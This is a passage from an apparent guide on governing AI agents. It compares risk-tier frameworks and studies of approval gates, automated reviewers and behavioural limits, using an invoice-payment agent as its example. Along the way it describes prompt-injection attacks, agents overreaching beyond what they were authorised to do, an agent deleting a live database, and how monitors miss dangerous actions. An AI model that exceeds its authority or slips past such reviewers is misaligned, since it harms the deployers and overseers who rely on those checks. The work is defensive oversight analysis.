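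Splitting "kill switch" into two requirements resolves most of the disagreement. Every agent should have a named owner who can revoke its access, which takes little effort. Medium- and high-risk agents also need a tested mechanism for halting work already in the queue. For the invoice agent, revoking access at 5 p.m. would not stop the forty payments already waiting for that evening's bank run.

### Where human oversight starts

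Liu and colleagues put basic human checks in the lowest tier, whereas Stanford's table doesn't list human oversight until the High tier. The two frameworks define a low-risk agent differently, so these placements don't directly contradict each other.

An agent qualifies for ARC's Tier 1 only if it scores 1 for autonomy, which means a person must approve every action. If that approval is removed, the agent moves to a higher tier. ARC is inconsistent here because its Tier 1 controls include human-on-the-loop practices, in which an agent acts while a person watches, but its rubric gives such an agent a 2 for autonomy, which puts it in Tier 2.

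Systems in Stanford's Low tier search, retrieve, summarise and cite. Nobody needs to approve a search, and a reader can ignore the summary. People become more involved at the Moderate tier, where a system needs a way to pass problems to a human, and at the High tier, where an agent may change important records or do things that are hard to undo.

Requiring human approval from the lowest tier up guards against agents wrongly labelled low-risk, while requiring it only at the highest tier saves reviewers' attention for the cases where it matters. Tying approval to actions partly achieves both, and three of the four frameworks include a rule of this kind. Stanford's best practices require human approval for spending, deletions, external communications and permission changes, whatever the agent's tier. IMDA asks for it before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and also when an agent does something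 unusual, such as accessing a database unrelated to its work. ASD and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

A low-risk agent under such a rule rarely triggers a request. If someone later gives it a tool for sending money, its first payment will trigger one, even if nobody has updated the agent's tier. This only works if the surrounding software recognises the payment and holds it, so somebody still has to configure the new tool correctly.

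### Adding controls or replacing them

Stanford states that each tier includes the actions of the tiers below it. Liu and colleagues don't say whether ARC works the same way. If the Tier 3 controls replaced those of Tier 2, the riskiest agents would have an outside auditor but no kill switch and no audit log, which an auditor would want to see first. The only sensible reading of ARC for these controls is that Tier 3 adds to Tier 2.

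Human approval is an exception because adding it can change an agent's tier. Suppose an agent is in Tier 3 because it runs at L5, where the user only observes. If the deployer carried up the strict Tier 1 check, in which a person approves every action, the agent would no longer be at L5. It would also leave Tier 3 unless one of its other scores was a 3. A deployer who wants to keep the agent autonomous has to replace approval with other controls, such as close monitoring and tighter limits on what the agent can access.

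The Five Eyes guidance matches controls to actions rather than agents. ASD and its partners recommend that more than one agent approve a moderate-stakes action, and that a human approve a high-stakes one "in addition to" that consensus. They presumably add the human because people and software make different mistakes, though agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes as each other.

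A workable rule is that each tier keeps every control from the tier below unless the deployer can name a stronger control that replaces it. Continuous monitoring can replace regular monitoring because it does the same job more often. An outside audit can't replace a log, and a kill switch can't replace approval of an irreversible payment, because the money may be gone before anyone uses the switch.

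### Not deploying the agent

For the riskiest work, some of these sources advise against using an agent at all. The Five Eyes guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and ASD gave individuals the same advice in August. Dayos, the company that sorts its IT tickets into three tiers, keeps its agent away from the top 10% and will reconsider specific tasks as safeguards improve.

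The Five Eyes position that agents should do only low-risk work is harder to apply than it first appears, because the same document explains how to approve high-stakes actions. The agencies may expect agents to drift into riskier work, since they ask for controls to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". They also describe widening an agent's access in phases, which implies that higher-risk work may come eventually. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put the advice more softly, telling organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

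A flat limit makes sense while nobody has shown that the heavier controls are enough. But organisations with a strong financial reason to automate payments will do so anyway, and a prohibition alone gives them no help.

Often there is a third option, which is not to use an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows serve some tasks better than agents do, and the Five Eyes guidance suggests considering whether the organisation needs the task at all. Much of the invoice agent's work suits a fixed workflow. Conventional software can compare a supplier, a quantity and a price with a purchase order and reach the same answer every time. The company would have much less to control if it used the AI model only to read untidy invoices and investigate mismatches, and left the payment to conventional software.

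### The EU AI Act sorts by purpose

The EU's AI Act also has a high-risk class, but an agent's autonomy and permissions don't determine whether it belongs there. The Act looks at the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies. (The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds its own agent can be both provider and deployer.)

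A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a machine or a medical device. The second is to have a purpose on a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception never covers a system that profiles people.

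Many agents that can do serious damage are therefore not high-risk under the Act. For example, an agent that can delete a retailer's entire customer database has no listed purpose. Ranking job applicants is a listed purpose, even if the program only advises a recruiter and would score 1 for action authority in ARC.

The difference makes sense because the Act mainly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. When a company's careless agent loses money, the company bears much of the loss and so has a reason to prevent it. A rejected applicant did not choose the ranking program and may never learn that it existed. But purpose is an awkward test for a general-purpose agent that does whatever its user asks. The Act partly covers this case, because a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

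Three of the duties for high-risk systems correspond to controls in the tier lists:

- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The deployer must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
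- **Conformity assessment.** Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, and must do so again after a substantial modification.

The Act's oversight duty includes a stopping mechanism, so the Act doesn't put human oversight and the kill switch on different tiers. Its requirements for outside checks are also weaker than ARC's recommendation of third-party validation for Tier 3. For most of the listed high-risk purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body may have to take part for biometric systems, and regulated products follow the procedures that already apply to them.

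These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

Paying suppliers is not a listed purpose, so neither version of the invoice agent is high-risk under the Act. That could change if the agent also judged whether a self-employed supplier was creditworthy, because assessing a person's credit is a listed purpose. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and using data analytics to find those whose decisions look unusual, since both may reveal careless approvals. If a company used an AI system to evaluate its clerks in this way, that system might be high-risk even though the invoice agent was not.

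### When agents work with other agents

ARC gives a system of several agents the tier of its riskiest member. This can understate the risk, because two medium-risk agents can be more dangerous together than either is alone. Liu and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of multi-agent systems to future work.

Suppose the company has an agent that prepares payments for a clerk to check, and adds a second agent that keeps supplier records up to date. Neither can release money, and both might be placed in Tier 2. If the records agent enters the wrong bank account, the payment agent copies it, and the clerk sees a payment that matches the record. The clerk's check is now much less useful, though neither agent's tier has changed. IMDA says that testing each agent individually can't predict everything they will do together. It suggests that deployers have agents communicate in fixed formats rather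 than free text, and limit the memory they share.

ASD and its partners describe a similar failure in a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, checks those permissions only once, and lets other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action. A tier based only on the riskiest agent would not draw attention to the tool.

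The available controls also depend on how far the company's governance extends over the other agents. Reid and colleagues call this extent the "tier", and the invoice agent shows why it matters.

A company that runs every agent itself can log them all, test them together and switch them all off. Once a supplier's agent starts sending invoices and answering queries, the company can do these things only on its own side and has to obtain the rest by contract. IMDA recommends agreeing on security and data protection, and asking for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. If the supplier can't provide them, the company should look for an alternative or narrow what the agent does.

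With an unknown agent, the company may have no contract to rely on and no one to call, so it has to rely on controls at its own boundary. The Five Eyes guidance recommends keeping a register of trusted agents and denying access to all others. By default, MSD restricts agents in outside vendors' software to that software, because the vendors may not have exhaustively tested actions that cross platforms. A kill switch also works only within the company's boundary, so it can stop the company's own agent but not the unknown one.

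A multi-agent system needs one label for its risk tier, which shows how much control the deployer should have, and another for the reach of the deployer's governance, which shows how much control is possible. If the tier calls for more control than the deployer can exercise, the deployer should restrict the connections between agents rather than add controls on paper that it can't enforce.

### Controls for the two invoice agents

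Under ARC, the version that pays suppliers itself is in Tier 3 and the version in which a clerk releases payments is in Tier 2. In the following list, each tier includes the controls from the tiers below it. The list also includes Stanford's requirements for internal workflow agents.

| Control | Agent pays (high) | Clerk releases (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Scores with reasons, permissions, a named owner | The same |
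| Human approval | A clerk resolves mismatches and approves payments above a set amount or to new bank details | A clerk resolves mismatches and releases every payment |
| Behavioural boundary | Pays only listed suppliers, up to a ceiling for each payment and each day; can't edit supplier records | Holds no credentials that could release money; can't edit supplier records |
| Audit log | Every match, payment and approval, in a log the agent can't alter | The same, including what the clerk saw and decided |
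| Monitoring | Continuous, with alerts early enough to stop the evening bank run | Regular, including how often the clerk refuses |
| Kill switch | Revokes access and holds queued payments; tested before launch | Revokes access and freezes prepared payments; tested before launch |
| Third-party validation | Before launch and after major changes | Not required |
| Reporting and sign-off | Any report a regulator requires; approval by the board or a senior executive | The owner's approval |
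| Review | Every year and after any change in tools or permissions | Periodically and after any such change |

Some entries in the table are judgements. ARC mentions board approval as a possibility for Tier 3, but the board of a mid-sized company may reasonably leave approval of an invoice agent to the finance director. Stanford requires a tested kill switch only at High. The table extends the test to the medium version because ARC calls for a switch there, and an untested one offers little assurance.

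The payment ceiling has a precedent in IMDA's case studies. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director reauthorises the payroll agent each month. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent can use and caps the total it can transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The invoice agent's daily ceiling could similarly be based on the purchase orders due for payment.

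The first column is also more permissive than most of the frameworks. Stanford requires human approval for spending, IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should need it, and the Five Eyes guidance says agents shouldn't take high-impact actions without it. A company that applied these rules to every payment would end up with the second version. But IMDA also describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount. The first version depends on that exception, so the company has to choose the amount carefully. For payments below that amount, the first version relies mainly on the ceiling and the list of suppliers for protection before the money leaves, while the second relies on the clerk.

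## Having a person or a model approve actions

An approval gate holds an agent's proposed action until a person or a program decides whether to allow it. The clerk who releases payments in the invoice example serves as one. Much of the evidence about approval comes from coding agents, and a second AI model increasingly approves their actions.

### How the gate works

A gate handles each request in five steps:

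1. The agent asks to use a tool, and the surrounding software holds the request.
2. The gate classifies the request by what it would do, such as read a record, change a file or send money.
3. Following the deployer's rules, it runs the action, refuses it or asks an approver.
4. If it asks, it shows the approver what the action would change and whether anyone could undo it.
5. It records the request, what the approver saw, the decision and the time taken. After a refusal it also tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for another way to do its task.

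Suppose a regular supplier's invoice for $18,400 arrives with a new account number. If the approval prompt shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the clerk is likely to approve the payment, because the name, the amount and the order all look right. A better prompt also shows that the account differs from the one the company has always paid, that the change arrived by email yesterday, and that nobody can cancel the payment after tonight's bank run. These details give the clerk a reason to phone the supplier.

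In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to show the approver what a command would do, though their approver was a model. They point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the script it runs, and the approver never sees that script. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there. It then gives the approver a short report of which files changed, what the command tried to send and which secrets it read. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the snapshot.

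On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. Wu and colleagues also built a test that pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one that uses the same command. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks and allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous ones, compared with at least 35.3% for the other systems. This test targets the weakness Caper was designed to fix, so the first comparison is probably fairer.

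A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the computer. Caper cuts off outbound network access because restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email. A bank payment can't have a trial run either, but accounting software can work out in advance what the payment would change.

### Confirmations, watch mode and refusals

The simplest product example is a confirmation prompt. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can only read by default and needs the user's approval to edit files or run commands. The index rates Claude Code's autonomy from L1 to L4, depending on the mode the user picks.

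OpenAI's browser agent Operator had a "watch mode", in which the user watches the agent work and can take over and hand back control. This is human-on-the-loop oversight, so it catches only what the user notices in time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes ticked in advance. People supervising an agent avoided more of these traps than the agent did alone, but supervision narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. The agents in that study are now old. Watching also takes as long as the task, so it is poorly suited to an agent that runs overnight.

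Some products block certain actions outright. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, has a category called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. For example, a company could use one to stop its invoice agent from editing supplier records.

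*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to have a separate agent approve or deny actions in the user's place. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited file and network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer steps in only when Codex needs to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee security, since the reviewer can make mistakes and checks only requests to cross the boundary.

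Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways of handling an agent's actions. The agent can read and search without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes for approval to a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from this model so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

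The reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again with more careful reasoning. A refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in the user, or stops if no user is present.

### People and a model facing the same commands

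In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

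The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts already let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. The fall may also have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester, and people who click quickly may make up more of the group that saw it late.

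Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have harmed them. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for people or for auto mode. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment mostly tested attention. It provides little evidence about cases where the user knows something the model doesn't, such as which of two databases is the spare copy.

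Data from ordinary use give some support to the concern that people approve actions carelessly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands and nobody knows what the right rate would be. Users may pay more attention to plans, or plans may be wrong more often.

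Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks turned off. If a model doesn't review actions for these users, the actions may not be reviewed at all.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they would also mislead if one mode triggered flags more readily.

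Outsiders have replicated little of this. The programmer Simon Willison asked for "more independent confirmation" of separate results in the same announcement, which covered attempts to hijack the agent. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents this year and hopes he is wrong (Willison, 2026).

### How often the automated reviewer is wrong

| Test of auto mode | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
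|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figures | 17% of 52 real cases of overreach | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic's August study | 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Not reported |
| Independent stress test, all actions | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Independent stress test, only actions the model reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

In the top row, reducing interruptions meant missing more overreach. With only its quick first judgement, the reviewer missed 6.6% of the overreach and stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. With the second look, it stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overreach.

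The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to spot.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer lets this through because the request seems to cover it.

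Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts to test auto mode when the user's aim is clear but the target, the blast radius or the level of risk is not. They checked 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Even among the 160 actions the model did review, it let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones, and it stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

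Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the files and destinations involved. Even so, a single miss rate for auto mode means little without a description of the actions tested. Auto mode catches most flagrantly dangerous actions but, at least in April, missed most cases where the user hadn't stated the limits.

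Stating the limits of an agent's task is an easy way to improve review. The instruction "Pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify whether the agent may pay a disputed one. If the instruction is "Pay invoices that match an approved order, and leave disputed ones alone", a reviewer can check each payment for a matching order and any dispute.

### Approving each action or writing rules in advance

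Coding commands are hard for most people to judge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied everyday actions instead, with participants from outside the software industry. As an example of overreach, Yan describes an agent that began deleting a researcher's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Yan preregistered the study, publishing the planned outcomes and exclusions before collecting the data.

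The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model let some actions run and asked the participant about the rest. Participants in the third group wrote four standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. (Yan separately tested a program that sorts real tools into such categories, but the user study didn't depend on it.)

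| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. They blocked 14.5 points less than the model filter, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

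The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 245 instances of overreach, the rules blocked 31, let 15 run and sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Private information was the clearest missed opportunity. Every action of that kind in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything legitimate, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know this when they chose, and "ask" looks like the careful choice.

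When asked, people who had written rules approved 67% of overreach, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. The reason isn't clear, though writing the rules may have made people feel protected already. The study can't test that explanation, and participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random, but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller than the others. If those recruits were more careless, they could have created part of the gap. However, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned. That estimate is rough (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2) because only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

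Some of the overreach was welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. The group still approved about 32% of the other overreaching actions. No real money or data was involved. The session took about 11 minutes, so long-term fatigue can't explain the result.

In the group with the model filter, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, so each one that ran did so because a participant had approved it. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 necessary actions. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. If it had asked the testers instead and they had given the same answers, all 800 would have run. People might pay more attention to a rare warning than to a routine prompt, but whether a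 gate asks for approval or blocks the action can matter more than how well it detects danger.

A deployer should use "ask" when the approver has information that determines whether to allow the action. For example, a clerk can phone a supplier to check a new bank account. The invoice agent should never be allowed to create its own supplier, so a clerk doesn't need to review that request.

### Can asking more often make an agent less safe?

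Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that it can. A program gives each action a risk score and sends every action above some threshold to a person. Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions run without review, but it also gives the reviewer more to read. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far:

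r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can do before they begin to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

Turan ran this on 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge:

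| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |

Sending everything to the reviewer is worse than sending about two thirds, because the harmless requests use up attention that the dangerous ones need.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had a model judge as three AI personas, prompted to be cautious, pragmatic or compliance-minded. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Nobody knows whether human reviewers would agree more or less.

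Anthropic's study can be used as a rough check on Turan's curve. Its testers also got worse, but their catch rate started at about 17% rather than 100%. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 would not change the best share to review, because catches would fall by the same proportion everywhere. It would shrink the benefit, since the reviewer would catch about 10% of the danger at the best setting and about 7% when reviewing everything. If real reviewers start out that weak, fewer prompts will help only a little, and the deployer would gain more from better prompts or outright refusals.

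### Checking finished work

Reviewers also miss problems when they have more time than a permission prompt allows. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed all the supplied checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

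In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent whether its code was correct. These checks can miss defects, just as a clerk who adds up an invoice again won't discover that its bank account has changed. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A participant could find this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero.

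The participants were poor judges of their own checking, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had resolved it. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

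This study was about finished code rather than single actions, so its 39% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. But it weakens the idea that slowing reviewers down would be enough. Reviewers also need to know what could be wrong and how to test for it.

### Adding a person after the automated reviewer

A cautious deployer might want both kinds of approval, with a person checking whatever the model lets through. Anthropic's figures give an idea of the benefit. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86.4%. If their errors were independent, meaning that a miss by one made a miss by the other no more likely, the share that both would miss is:

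0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 0.095

The person would cut misses from 11% to about 9.5%.

The same study gives reason to doubt that people and the model make independent errors. People blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Commands that looked harmless to the model tended to look harmless to people too. Auto mode alone missed 11.0% of the 1,053 commands, and both missed 10.4% (110), so adding a person reduced the miss rate by about half a percentage point.

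It could be even smaller in practice. The testers had no reason to think the commands had already been screened, but a reviewer who knows that a model has passed an action may check it less carefully. The reviewer would also have to read nearly everything, because a model with a 0.4% false-alarm rate lets almost all harmless actions through. The remaining dangerous actions would be rarer and harder to spot.

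Human approval could be more useful where the person knows things the model can't. For example, an accounts clerk may remember that a supplier closed last month. Errors made for different reasons overlap less, so a person with separate information can be a better second check than a person reading the same text as the model. In the high-risk invoice agent, the clerk should therefore see the few payments that depend on such knowledge, with the supplier's history beside them, rather than every payment the model has passed.

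### What to measure

A deployer can learn from its own records whether approval is working. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of requests that reviewers refuse. If a model flags actions first, the deployer should also count how often reviewers approve the flagged ones. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the flagged overreach. Neither figure means much by itself. A clerk who refuses 3% of payments may be careless, or may be refusing exactly the 3% that are bad. A sudden change is more informative, as is a large difference between two clerks who handle similar work.

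Review times are also easy to log, and IMDA suggests tracking them. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they approved every one. A clerk who releases forty payments in one minute can't have compared forty bank accounts. A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful check, because the clerk may have been away from the desk.

A company can measure the miss rate directly by planting test actions, because it already knows the right answers. Anthropic's method is safe to copy because the software shows the clerk a false payment, records the decision and discards the payment either way. Some tests should be obvious and others subtle, such as a single changed digit in an account number. They should appear both early and late in the day, since a clerk may miss far more by late afternoon. The company should also include odd-looking but legitimate payments to measure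 false alarms, and give the same set to any automated reviewer.

Estimating how often a reviewer catches bad actions takes a fair number of tests. If a clerk catches 18 of 20 planted payments, the clerk's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. One test a week gives about 50 results a year, which is enough to notice a serious problem but not a small decline.

The tests may also improve the clerk's reviewing. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51% in the next three, though practice may account for some of that. People resolved half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, occasional tests will not keep a clerk alert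 for long, and the company would do better to use the results to decide which payments the clerk should review.

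## Setting and enforcing behavioural boundaries

A behavioural boundary is a limit the deployer sets in advance, whereas an approval gate requires someone to decide about each action as it comes up. The boundary applies whether or not anybody is watching, though its reliability depends on where the deployer implements it.

### Instructions, judging models and system limits

A deployer can write a limit into the agent's instructions, have a second model check the agent's actions against it, or build it into the software around the agent.

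Instructions are quick to write and can express limits that ordinary software can't check, such as "don't pay if the supplier's email seems odd". But they don't guarantee how the agent will behave, because the model interprets them along with everything else it reads. The researcher whose agent deleted her emails had told it to confirm first. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2025) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent could do this because it still had access to the database.

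A judging model can take context into account and gives the deployer a second chance to catch an error. It also makes errors, as auto mode did when it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

Limits in the surrounding system don't depend on a model's judgement. The software gives the same answer to the same request, whatever reasoning led the agent to make it. These limits take several forms:

- Permissions determine which tools and records the agent can use.
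- Allow-lists name the acceptable suppliers, recipients or websites and exclude all others.
- Spending caps limit the amount per action or over a period.
- Isolated environments give the agent a separate place to run code and edit files, so that its mistakes stay there.
- Network limits determine which outside systems the agent can reach.

A limit on an agent's behaviour holds only if every route to the restricted action passes through the check that enforces it, and it covers only what somebody thought to write down. An isolated environment can't contain the effects of an agent that has to pay real suppliers, and agents under test have escaped environments that their operators believed were closed.

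IMDA tells deployers to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits". If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the deployer should make it impossible for the agent to call that tool, rather than ask it not to. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA likewise recommends that software enforce human approval where possible, because an agent can lose track of an instruction to ask for it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

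IMDA supports this advice with reasons and company examples, but no measurements. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. On a benchmark called ASB, these attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time against an undefended agent. Three defences that only changed the wording or layout of the agent's prompt were ineffective. The Progent system, which applies rules to the agent's tool calls, cut the success rate to 3.9%.

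That agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and later models resist such attacks better. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent but 6.8% against one running on Claude Sonnet 4. Rules still helped the Claude Sonnet 4 agent, cutting the attack success rate to 0.5%.

### Building the boundary

Setting boundaries starts with listing the agent's tools and what each one can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which details the agent can fill in (such as recipient and amount), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent.

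*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited popular software kits for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a payment tool could pay any amount to anyone unless the developer or the payment service adds a check.

The most important limit on the invoice agent is what it can enter in a tool call. If the payment tool accepts a bank account number, the agent can misread one and pay a stranger. The company can instead build a tool that accepts only a supplier number and an invoice number. The accounting software then looks up the account, so the agent never enters an account number. Similarly, Terminal 3's payroll agent receives only reference codes for employees, while separate secure hardware handles their salaries and bank details.

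This approach needs narrow tools. IMDA points out that an agent operating a computer through its screen and keyboard can do anything a person could do there, so a list of tools hardly limits it. The company should therefore not let the invoice agent operate the accounting program this way.

The agent needs its own identity. If it logs in as a clerk, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the clerk made a payment. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to an accountable person or department. The agent's authority should not exceed that of the person who granted it, should not pass to other agents, and should expire after a set time or session. For example, if a credential lasts for only one batch of invoices, someone who finds it a week later can't use it.

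The deployer then grants only the access the work requires. Excess access is common. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills (packages that add abilities to an agent) and confirmed that 6,590, or 9.6%, could do more than their tasks required. Constraining those skills cut the excess actions in its tests by 89% without preventing legitimate tasks.

Numeric limits should be based on the company's own records. If nine in ten past invoices were below $5,000, a cap at that amount sends one in ten to a clerk. An hourly limit should be slightly above activity in the busiest normal hour, because a much higher limit will stop very little.

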